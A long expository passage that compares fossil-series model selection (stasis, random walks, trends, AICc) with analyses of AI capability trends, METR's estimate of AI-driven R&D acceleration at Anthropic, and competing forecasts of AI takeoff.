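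These tests had low power, so they often missed real stasis and real trends. In a simple version that looks only at net change, a change counts as a trend if it is among the largest 5% that a random walk would produce, and as stasis if it is among the smallest 5%. Ten samples give nine steps, so a random walk with a typical step size of s typically ends up 3s from its start, and a change must reach 5.9s to count as a trend. A lineage with a real trend of 0.5s per interval moves 4.5s on average, and the test detects the trend only about a third of the time.

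The test is even worse at detecting stasis, because random walks often end near their starting point. When a lineage really is in stasis, the test detects it 15% of the time with nine steps and 47% of the time with a hundred. The published tests used more information than this one but had the same weakness. Most series therefore counted as random walks by default, and nobody could tell whether the lineage had wandered or the paleontologist had too few samples.

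### Comparing models on equal terms

In the 2000s, Hunt and others began comparing three models instead of treating one explanation as the default. The stasis model has two parameters, the fixed average and the variance around it. The random walk has only one, the variance of its steps. The trend model is a random walk whose average step is not zero, so that average is a second parameter.

For each model, a computer finds the parameter values that make the observed series most probable. The resulting probability, L, measures how well the model fits. Extra parameters can improve the fit even when they describe only noise, so the Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty for each one:

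AIC = −2 ln L + 2K

Here K is the number of parameters, and a lower score is better. With few observations, researchers use a corrected version, AICc, which adds 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1) for n observations. They then convert the scores into weights that add up to one. A model's weight is proportional to e^(−Δ/2), where Δ is the gap between its score and the best score.

Hunt gives these results for the disputed trilobite series:

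| Model | Parameters | AICc | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stasis, a sudden shift, then stasis | 4 | 7.42 | 0.505 |
| Random walk | 1 | 8.01 | 0.375 |
| Trend | 2 | 10.31 | 0.119 |
| Stasis throughout | 2 | 49.48 | 0.000 |

The sudden shift that Cisne saw ranks first despite its four parameters, but it leads the random walk by odds of only 1.3 to 1. A steady trend does worse, and unbroken stasis can be ruled out. The weights compare only the models tested, so if Hunt had left out the sudden shift, the random walk would have had a weight of 0.76 and looked like a fairly clear winner.

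*Gradual or pulsed evolution* (Hunt, 2008) analysed two more series for which paleontologists had proposed bursts. The body size of *Pseudocubus vema*, a single-celled plankton species, increased suddenly once and later began to follow a random walk. In Malmgren's foraminifera, the best model had two periods of stasis with faster change between them, but the faster change had no built-in direction.

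The foraminifera also show that model comparison can't correct for wrong dates or missing branches. If MacLeod's re-dating of that rock is right, a model fitted to the old dates describes the wrong timeline, however precise the fit. According to *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023*, Hull and Norris also found in 2009 that the lineage had split after all, and quickly by geological standards. Better statistics could not have revealed the split, because the series did not include the other branch.

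### Checking the method on known histories

Hohmann and colleagues also tested how well AICc identifies the right model in simulations without gaps in the rock. They took between 5 and 200 samples from two million years of each kind of evolution. With five samples, AICc favored a random walk for every simulated trend, and usually for stasis too. With more than 25 samples, it gave stasis and trends weights above 0.9 when they were the true model.

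The failure with five samples follows from the formula, which gives the random walk a total penalty of 3.3 points and each of the other two models 10. The random walk therefore starts with a lead of nearly seven points, compared with only about two when there are 100 samples.

When the data came from a true random walk, the weight of the correct model fell as the series grew, from between 0.8 and 1 with five samples to an average of 0.6 with 200. A random walk is a special case of the trend model, with an average step of zero, so the trend model never fits worse. In a long series, the random walk's only advantage is the two-point penalty on the trend model for its extra parameter. A two-point lead corresponds to a weight of 0.73, and adding more samples cannot raise the random walk's weight against the trend model above that. Another criterion, BIC, avoids this ceiling because its penalty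 per parameter is ln n points instead of two, which grows with the number of samples, n.

Some real series are short enough for the first problem to matter. In 2007 Hunt compared the three models on 251 series, the shortest of which had six samples. Random walks fitted best in 49% of cases, stasis in 46% and trends in 5%. Some of those random walks may be lineages in stasis that paleontologists sampled too few times.

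### What hundreds of fossil series show

Two larger compilations followed. *Simple versus complex models of trait evolution and stasis* (Hunt, Hopkins and Lidgard, 2015) analysed 709 series, and *Tempo does not correlate with mode in the fossil record* (Voje, 2016) analysed 450. Each series tracks one trait in one unbranched lineage.

| Best-fitting model | Hunt and colleagues (709 series) | Voje (450 series) |
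|---|---|---|
| Stasis throughout | 38% | 34% |
| Trend throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Random walk or a more complex pattern | 53% | 54% |

The two studies shared some series, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Hunt and colleagues also tried models in which the pattern changes partway through, such as stasis interrupted by a burst. When those models are counted, the best model included at least some stasis in 63% of the series and a trend in 13%.

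Trends are probably even rarer in nature than in these tables, because of the bias towards publishing change that Gould and Eldredge complained about in 1977. The size of a trend can also be hard to estimate. Ergon (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data* that with realistic measurement errors, the estimated variance of the steps is often negative. A variance can't be negative, so researchers have to set it to zero. The model then becomes a perfectly steady trend plus sampling error, and it can overstate or understate the real trend.

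Stasis is less often the best-fitting model in series that span more time. A trait may hover around one value for 200,000 years, but that value is more likely to shift over two million. Taking more samples from the same period, by contrast, makes true stasis easier to recognise.

On these figures, stasis is about three or four times as common as the steady trends of phyletic gradualism, but most series fit neither pattern.

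### Whether a random walk can count as stasis

The review *Punctuated equilibria from 2008 to 2023* draws on the same compilations but reports overwhelming support for punctuated equilibrium. It attributes most of the contrary results to changes in the definition of stasis.

A lineage that follows a random walk but finishes close to where it began can still be static in Eldredge and Gould's sense, because they never required a fixed average. Voje acknowledged this but argued that small movements back and forth can add up to a lot of evolution, even with little net change. In response, the review gives the example of a baseball runner who takes a 15-foot lead off first base and returns, three times over. The runner has covered 90 feet, the distance to second base, but is still on first.

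The review is right about what Eldredge and Gould claimed, but its test, that the oldest and youngest samples should be statistically indistinguishable, ignores everything between them. A lineage like the Nevada sticklebacks, whose heavy armour came and went, could pass. The result also depends on how many fossils the collector found. Suppose a species' shells widened by half a millimetre, with a standard deviation of one millimetre. The test would miss the difference about four times in five with ten shells from each end, but almost never with a thousand. A better test would set in advance how much net change counts as little.

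The two sides agree that trends are rare. They disagree about the large group of random walks and mixed patterns. If all of those series had little net change, stasis would describe about nine-tenths of the 709 series instead of 38%. The true figure must be lower than nine-tenths, because some unbranched lineages changed a great deal. The land snail *Mandarina*, for instance, changed markedly in shell width. Researchers could narrow the range by reporting each series' net change alongside its best-fitting model.

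A model can also fit better than its rivals and still describe the data badly. In 2018 Voje and colleagues devised four checks of whether a series behaves as it should under the stasis model. Stasis fitted 263 of their 572 series best, but only 172 of those passed. In the bryozoan *Metrarabdotos*, 41% of the data failed. One objection, raised in the review, is that applying several tests to the same data produces false alarms. If four independent checks each wrongly failed 5% of good series, 19% of good series would fail at least one. The observed failure rates, 35% and 41%, are about twice that, so false alarms probably explain only part of the result.

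The models also don't necessarily correspond to separate kinds of evolution. Hunt and colleagues used a long record of past temperatures to simulate traits adapting to a changing climate. This one process reproduced important features of the fossil results, including how common stasis is. A series can therefore fit the stasis model best even though the lineage was adapting the whole time.

### A bend in the AI trend

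Hunt recommends dropping the word "gradual" and asking instead whether change has a direction and whether it follows the same rules throughout. The best AI scores clearly have a direction. The dispute over acceleration is about whether they follow the same rules throughout.

Epoch AI first tested for a change in pace using ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. Of 149 models, 17 had set a record. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to those 17 scores, and then two lines that met at a breakpoint, trying 5,000 possible dates for it. With the best-fitting breakpoint, 8 April 2024, the frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

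On the ECI, the two-line model's AIC was 5.2 points better, which corresponds to odds of 13.5 to 1 in its favor. With only 17 observations, though, the comparison needs the small-sample correction that paleontologists use. This reduces the odds to about 4 to 1, using Epoch AI's count of two parameters for the single line and four for the pair. Even those odds may overstate the case for two lines, because that count treats the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, although the computer could choose the best of 5,000 dates.

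Epoch AI also repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the data, and two lines had a better AIC than one in 90% of them. The size and date of the change were much less certain. The 90% interval for the speed-up ran from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for the breakpoint ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

The scores may also follow a pattern that neither model includes, in which fast progress pauses and then resumes. Google's GLaM scored 109 in December 2021 and GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, a pace of about 13 points a year. The record then rose by less than one point in almost a year. The slow line before April 2024 therefore combines a fast stretch with a pause, and some of the later acceleration may be a return to the earlier pace. The early scores are too uncertain to establish this, since GLaM's could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 116. But a model with a pause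 in the middle deserved to be tested, just as the sudden-shift model did for the trilobites.

### Eight curves and four versions of the data

Epoch AI ran a more demanding comparison in April 2026. It used four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, the machine-learning test that allows only five attempts. To each it fitted eight curves, with t as time in years:

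| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Line with at most one breakpoint | – | constant, or changes once |
| Logarithmic acceleration | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount every year |
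| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises, at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at time t₀ |

Because the time horizons are already logarithms, the exponential curve means that their doubling time keeps shrinking.

Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways, because the choice of observations can make progress appear to accelerate. The first version kept only models that set a record on release. The second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third recorded the best available score on every day. The fourth joined successive records with sloping lines, so that several releases close together would not look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

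Epoch AI tested the curves on later data instead of relying on a penalty for extra parameters. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to scores up to June 2024 and compared the forecasts with later scores. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated the process. Before looking at the results, it chose the average error over the following six months as its main measure. Each error is squared before averaging, so large misses count heavily. A curve with too many parameters tends to do poorly on this test even without a penalty, because it follows the noise in old data and then misses the new data.

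The reasoning split performed best on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics. In all three, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single straight line performed best. This result is ambiguous in much the same way as an old test that failed to reject a random walk. It may be that nothing changed, or that the few WeirdML scores from before reasoning models were not enough to detect a change.

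To test each ranking, Epoch AI removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily data, and checked whether another curve then ranked first. It calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test. On any single measure, several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the split, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

### The same past and different futures

An invented example shows how curves can agree about the past and disagree about the future. Suppose an index stands at 120 at the start, 135 after two years and 160 after four. A line with one bend, a quadratic, an exponential and a hyperbola can all pass through those three points exactly:

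| Curve | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 4.5 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line with one bend | 127.5 | 147.5 | 166 | 185 | 210 |
| Quadratic | 126.3 | 146.3 | 168 | 195 | 240 |
| Exponential | 126.6 | 145.9 | 169 | 202 | 271 |
| Hyperbola | 126.7 | 145.7 | 169 | 210 | 360 |

During the first four years, the curves never differ by more than about two points. Recent ECI scores are typically uncertain by two or three points either way, so nobody could choose between the curves from data like these. Six months after the last observation, the gap is still only three points, but it grows to 25 after two years and 150 after four. The hyperbola becomes infinite in year ten, when the bent line is at 235.

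Epoch AI's six-month test is good for finding a curve that forecasts the next few releases. It does little to distinguish a one-time change of pace from a pace that keeps rising, the difference that matters most for takeoff. Forecasts two years ahead would separate the curves better, but the data cover too short a period to test many of them.

If progress followed a smooth accelerating curve, the reasoning models' scores should have risen faster in the second half of their history than in the first. According to Epoch AI, the record rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.0 in August 2025, and then to 162.5 in June 2026, a pace of almost 15 points a year in both periods. This is some evidence for a change of pace followed by steady progress. But an error of three points in the first or last score would change the pace for that period by more than three points a year, so the scores can't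 rule out a moderate further acceleration.

### A label chosen in hindsight

The reasoning split had an advantage over the smooth curves because it used information about the models as well as their dates. The ECI forecasts start from June 2024, three months before the first reasoning models came out, so a forecaster making the first one had no second line to extend and no reason to expect a jump. The split describes the change well in hindsight, but its success doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the change.

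The reasoning label also depends almost entirely on release date. In its September 2026 update, Epoch AI counts every model up to GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and every later model as reasoning. The two groups overlap for less than six months, so comparing them is nearly the same as comparing 2023 and 2024 with 2025 and 2026. Anything else that changed around the end of 2024 would fit the data about as well. Epoch AI mentions that companies were also using more computing power to answer each question, and more reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers.

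The jump in scores between other models and reasoning models may explain why the earlier analysis found a breakpoint in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model existed. In the September update, the line for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the line for the others, or about nine months of progress at the slower pace. Two lines that have to meet cannot include a jump, so the steeper one must start rising early to reach the later scores. The reasoning line, if extended backwards, crosses the other in February 2024. Forcing the lines to meet could therefore produce an early breakpoint even if nothing unusual happened that spring.

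But there is some reason to doubt that only reasoning models sped up. Among non-reasoning models, the record barely moved between March 2023 and February 2024, from 126.2 to 126.5, then rose 11 points to 137.6 over the following year. That is much closer to the reasoning models' 14 points a year than to the 6 points a year of the non-reasoning trend as a whole. This comparison has its own hindsight problem, because the choice of February 2024 comes from looking at the scores. GPT-4's score could also be several points too high.

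A trend line is a much better test when it is fixed before the results come in. The September update extends the reasoning line beyond the data, with a 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model. For 3 December 2026, the line is at 168.8 and the interval runs from 165.2 to 175.0. When Epoch AI collected the data on 1 September, Claude Fable 5 had held the record since June with 162.5, while the line had already reached about 165. A new record of 164 in early December would be evidence that progress had slowed. A record of 180 would suggest that the pace had risen again and favour the accelerating curves over a single change of speed.

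## Inferring the cause of a change in pace

A record ECI score of 180 wouldn't show why AI progress had sped up. AI might be doing more of the research, companies might have bought more chips, or a new training method might have started to produce results. Paleontologists have had a similar problem for fifty years. The mechanism that Eldredge and Gould proposed for punctuated equilibrium turned out to be wrong, even though part of the pattern they described was real.

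### Mayr's genetic revolutions

Eldredge and Gould took their mechanism largely from Ernst Mayr. He thought the genes of a large population are so well adjusted to one another that the species resists change. A few isolated animals carry only a sample of those genes, so Mayr expected the old balance to break down among them and a new one to form quickly. He called this a genetic revolution.

Biologists have mostly abandoned genetic revolutions as an explanation for bursts, because later research did not support them. This weakened the claim that most change happens at speciation, since Mayr's account of genetic revolutions had been the main argument for it in 1972. It did not affect the evidence for stasis, which comes from measuring fossils.

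A burst of change at speciation could have other causes. The new species may be adapting to a different way of life, or its members may have begun to prefer different traits in their mates. But living populations sometimes change quickly without splitting, so speciation isn't necessary for fast change.

In 1987 Douglas Futuyma proposed an account in which speciation need not speed up evolution. Populations often adapt to local conditions, but the changes rarely last, because the populations die out or interbreed with their neighbours. Speciation preserves the changes by ending the interbreeding.

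Suppose the snails in one bay evolve shells two millimetres wider than those of the rest of their species. If they then merge with ten times as many ordinary snails, the average shell ends up less than 0.2 millimetres wider than before. If they have already become a separate species, the full two-millimetre difference remains. The snails in the bay evolved equally fast in both cases, but a collector would report stasis in the first and a burst at speciation in the second.

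The processes Mayr and Futuyma describe could therefore leave the same fossil series at one cliff. Samples from many places would help tell them apart, because if Futuyma is right, local populations across a species' range should show short-lived changes even while the species as a whole stays the same. Few paleontologists have followed one species through several regions.

A third account doesn't need speciation. Biologists picture the form best suited to current conditions as a peak that natural selection pushes a population to climb. Even weak selection usually gets the population to the top too fast for fossils to show the climb, so over long periods fossils mostly record how the peak moves. A peak that fluctuates within limits produces stasis, one that wanders produces a random walk, and one that shifts suddenly produces a burst of change. A trend requires conditions to keep changing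 in one direction for hundreds of thousands of years, which may be why trends are rare.

Hunt and colleagues simulated traits adapting to past temperatures, using a moving peak of this kind. The simulation produced trends, random walks and stasis in proportions very close to those found in fossils, but other processes might produce the same proportions.

The pace of change is sometimes more useful for ruling out causes than for identifying them. Biologists can calculate roughly how fast chance alone should alter a trait, and most fossil lineages change far too slowly for chance to be the main influence. This argument works because biologists can estimate the effect of chance without relying on the pattern of change in the fossils. The equivalent for AI would be to measure research inputs, such as staff, chips and help from AI systems.

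### Three strengths of feedback

A simple model of AI that improves AI is

dA/dt = cA^φ

Here A is ability and dA/dt is how fast it improves. The number φ describes how strongly present ability affects further improvement, and c stands for everything else, including researchers and chips. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, cA^(φ−1). If φ is below 1, this rate falls as A rises, so growth is slower than exponential. If φ is exactly 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, the rate rises as A rises, and starting from A = 1, ability reaches infinity after 1/(c(φ−1)) years. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model must break down before then.

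The table shows three versions of the model, each with c chosen so that A doubles from 1 to 2 in the first year:

| φ | Half a year | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.46 | 2 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1.5 | 1.37 | 2 | 5.8 | 68 |

With φ at 1.5, ability becomes infinite after about three years and five months. None of the curves contains a jump. Halfway through the first year, the highest and lowest curves differ by less than a tenth of a doubling, while a typical error in one of METR's time horizons is about half a doubling. A forecaster with a year of data could not tell the curves apart.

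Even a long exponential trend would not show that φ is 1, because c can grow too. If φ is 0.5 and c rises by 41% a year, A can double every year indefinitely, because hiring and new chips exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

If φ is 1 and a better training method doubles c, a graph of A's logarithm bends once and is then straight again. If φ is above 1, the graph keeps bending, though perhaps very slowly. The growth rate doubles each time A rises by a factor of 2^(1/(φ−1)), which is fourfold if φ is 1.5 and about a thousandfold if φ is 1.1. It may therefore take years to distinguish weak feedback from a one-time improvement using scores alone, so evidence from inside a company helps.

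### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR did this in the autumn of 2026 and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff equal to about two and a half full-time people reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing power, headcount and AI use. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic did not offer access.

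According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though Anthropic gave METR free access to its models. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much models improve because of better methods), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting details that could speed up other developers. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where a redaction mattered. Anthropic also dropped a planned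 check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

Bot Mutiny gives METR's main figures, several of which Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*:

| Quantity | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
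| The same, across alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | perhaps 80% |

The index is Anthropic's version of the ECI. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got the wider range by changing its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. This is the problem of unequal units again. At 1.1, there would be almost no acceleration to explain.

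METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's index may have scored the company's earlier models too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the first reason is correct, the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9.

The unreleased models matter because they fill gaps in the public series. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the public scores alone could show a single step at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Recent internal models make that interpretation hard to defend, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But there can be both a step and a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before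 also fit the data well.

### What the 80% refers to

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It could check this in much the same way biologists check for random drift, because Anthropic's records showed how much compute went into training. The share due to AI is much harder to establish, since nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have progressed without it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about that share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR called its 80% figure a guess with substantial uncertainty.

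The figure applies to October 2026. METR thought that other factors had probably played a large part when the pace first rose in late 2025. If the pace then stayed near twice the old rate while AI's share grew, the other factors must have weakened. They could have, since the benefit of a new training method may run out. A straight line on a graph can therefore have different causes at its start and end.

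The phrase "80% of the acceleration" is ambiguous. If the pace has doubled, it could mean that AI accounts for 80% of the added speed, which would make progress 1.8 times as fast. It could also mean that AI accounts for 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale, which would make progress 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as fast.

That difference could matter for Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy's threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. If AI has to account for the whole doubling, METR's central figures fall slightly short. METR also used a different baseline from the policy's, a period that may have been unusually slow for Anthropic.

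In August, Anthropic had publicly put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of 2 in its risk report. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. No measurement here is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

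### Rival explanations for the same bend

Reasoning models could explain much of Anthropic's acceleration without any AI help with research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI's ECI scores began to climb faster in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's in late 2025. People attributed OpenAI's speedup to the new training method and Anthropic's to AI help with research, but the same method might have caused both, reaching Anthropic a year later.

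This explanation accounts for the similar size of the two changes. If it is right, Anthropic's slope should stay at its new level, whereas strong feedback from AI research should make the slope rise further. METR saw internal evidence that might already distinguish between the two explanations, but most of it is redacted.

The combined total for several companies can also speed up while each company grows at a steady rate, as a frontier shared by two steady companies can. Todd gives the example of the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Over that time, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If OpenAI's revenue grows 3.5-fold in a year and Anthropic's tenfold, their total grows 4.8-fold when Anthropic starts with 20% of it and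 8-fold when Anthropic starts with 70%.

Pretraining loss can help narrow down the causes. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI published its loss trend in November 2026, and Kaplan (2026) responded in December with Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. If a company's ECI scores start rising faster while its loss stays on its old trend, the second stage of training is the likelier source. If the loss also starts falling faster, reinforcement learning cannot be the whole explanation. AI researchers could have contributed to either stage, so the comparison can indicate which stage improved but not who improved it.

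OpenAI's loss trend does bend in the spring of 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that this happened because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model code-named Spud then brought two years of research into use at once. Suppose researchers find one unit of improvement a month but cannot use any of it for 24 months. The curve stays flat for two years and then rises by 24 units, although the pace of research never changed. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation.

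### Evidence from Google and OpenAI

If AI help doubled Anthropic's pace, other leading companies with similar tools should see some effect too. Google reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

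The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His remark is weaker evidence than a series of scores, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because the gains he had in mind may be too recent to appear in the October index.

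AI could also have kept the index's growth rate steady. If improvements become harder to find, a company needs more effort each year to maintain its pace, and AI may have supplied some of that effort. AI's contribution could then be large even though the growth rate stayed flat, much as a fossil lineage can stay in stasis while selection constantly acts on it. Finding out would require knowing how Google's index would have moved without AI.

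OpenAI's data show a similar gap between activity and results. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, reads a company report as showing that researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had grown about tenfold since July and lines of code about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against a large AI-driven speed-up at Anthropic. It is some evidence, but the number of experiments doesn't measure how informative each one is. Researchers who get better ideas from AI might learn more from the same number of experiments.

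### From a doubled pace to a forecast

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more. The argument has three steps.

Models improve both because methods get better and because companies train them with more compute. Suppose each contributes half of the old pace and the growth of compute hasn't changed. For the overall pace to double, methods must improve three times as fast as before, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If methods contributed two-thirds of the old pace, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

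Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that research output is proportional to the square root of each. With the same computing power, research that is two to three times as fast then requires labour that is four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore ends with a rough figure of ten.

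The second step is the most sensitive. If output depends on labour to the power 0.7 instead of 0.5, the range becomes about 2.7 to 4.8. At a power of 0.3, it becomes 10 to 39. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, which is close to Cotra's ten, but METR considered the polls very loose evidence. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. (Those programmers had weaker tools and less practice with them.)

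The amount of code gives a lower figure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding was half of a researcher's work, nothing else became faster, and the square-root rule holds, researchers were √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. If half of the new code is padding, the figure falls to 2. But these estimates leave out any help AI gave with ideas or analysis, and the tools have improved since then.

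Cotra's forecast also assumes that the acceleration compounds. Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year. A simplified example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose next year begins at twice the old pace. If the pace stays there, the year brings as much progress as two years at the old pace. If the pace instead doubles again with every two years' worth of progress, the year brings 3.4 years' worth, and the pace becomes infinite after about 17 months.

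METR's main analysis describes a faster pace since October 2025, not one that has doubled repeatedly, so compounding is an assumption about the future. New scores may soon show whether it holds. Anthropic's index is rising by about 29 points a year, on dprkay's reading of METR's graph. Over another year, it would gain about 29 points at a constant pace and about 49 in the compounding example. That difference is far larger than the usual errors, although Anthropic's models are already close to the maximum score on many of the benchmarks.

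The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, also changed its forecast because of METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a great deal. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Previously, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

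Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of their scenario. They infer this lead from the size of the speed-up, so it is right only if METR's guess about AI's share of the increase in pace is right. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 50% of that on a logarithmic scale, AI's effect is 1.41 instead of 1.74. At 20% it is 1.15, which is at the bottom of the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year.

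In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who models AI takeoff, regards METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more chips. That acceleration requires a complete loop, in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Recent progress suggests to Davidson that the first link is much stronger than he had thought. If AI was not the main cause of the faster pace, he argues, then the last link must be stronger instead, because the same research effort brought more progress. The middle link is the least certain, since computing power for experiments could still become a bottleneck.

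The researcher Ege Erdil gave a slower forecast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate published by Dwarkesh Patel. Erdil estimated about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. In essays from 2025, Erdil had argued that AI research needs both thinking and computing power, so greatly increasing one achieves little without more of the other.

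Present data may be compatible with both Erdil's assumption and Cotra's. Suppose each research step takes three days of work and then a day of waiting for an experiment. If AI makes the work nine times as fast, the step takes a day and a third instead of four days, so research goes three times as fast. Cotra's square-root rule gives the same answer for the same help from AI, but the two soon diverge:

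| Speed-up of the work | Research speed-up with a fixed day of waiting | Research speed-up under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 32 |

With the fixed wait, research can never go more than four times as fast, however good the AI becomes. Davidson thinks the recent speed-up rules out the strongest views of this kind, in which a shortage of computing power would already have prevented it, but doesn't rule out a limit that comes a little later. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis, which would help most in choosing between the two columns.

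## What other technologies and human evolution can say about a single AI history

Paleontologists had hundreds of fossil series to compare, so they could stop arguing over whether evolution is steady or punctuated and ask how often each pattern occurs. AI has only one history, so nobody can count how many takeoffs contained a jump. Forecasters instead compare AI mostly with other technologies and with the evolution of human intelligence.

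### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and colleagues last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends, from bridge spans to chess program ratings. To find technologies that might have advanced abruptly, the researchers asked on social media, offered a bounty and searched Google Images for graphs showing abrupt changes. They collected about ninety suggestions and investigated some of those for which they could find historical data.

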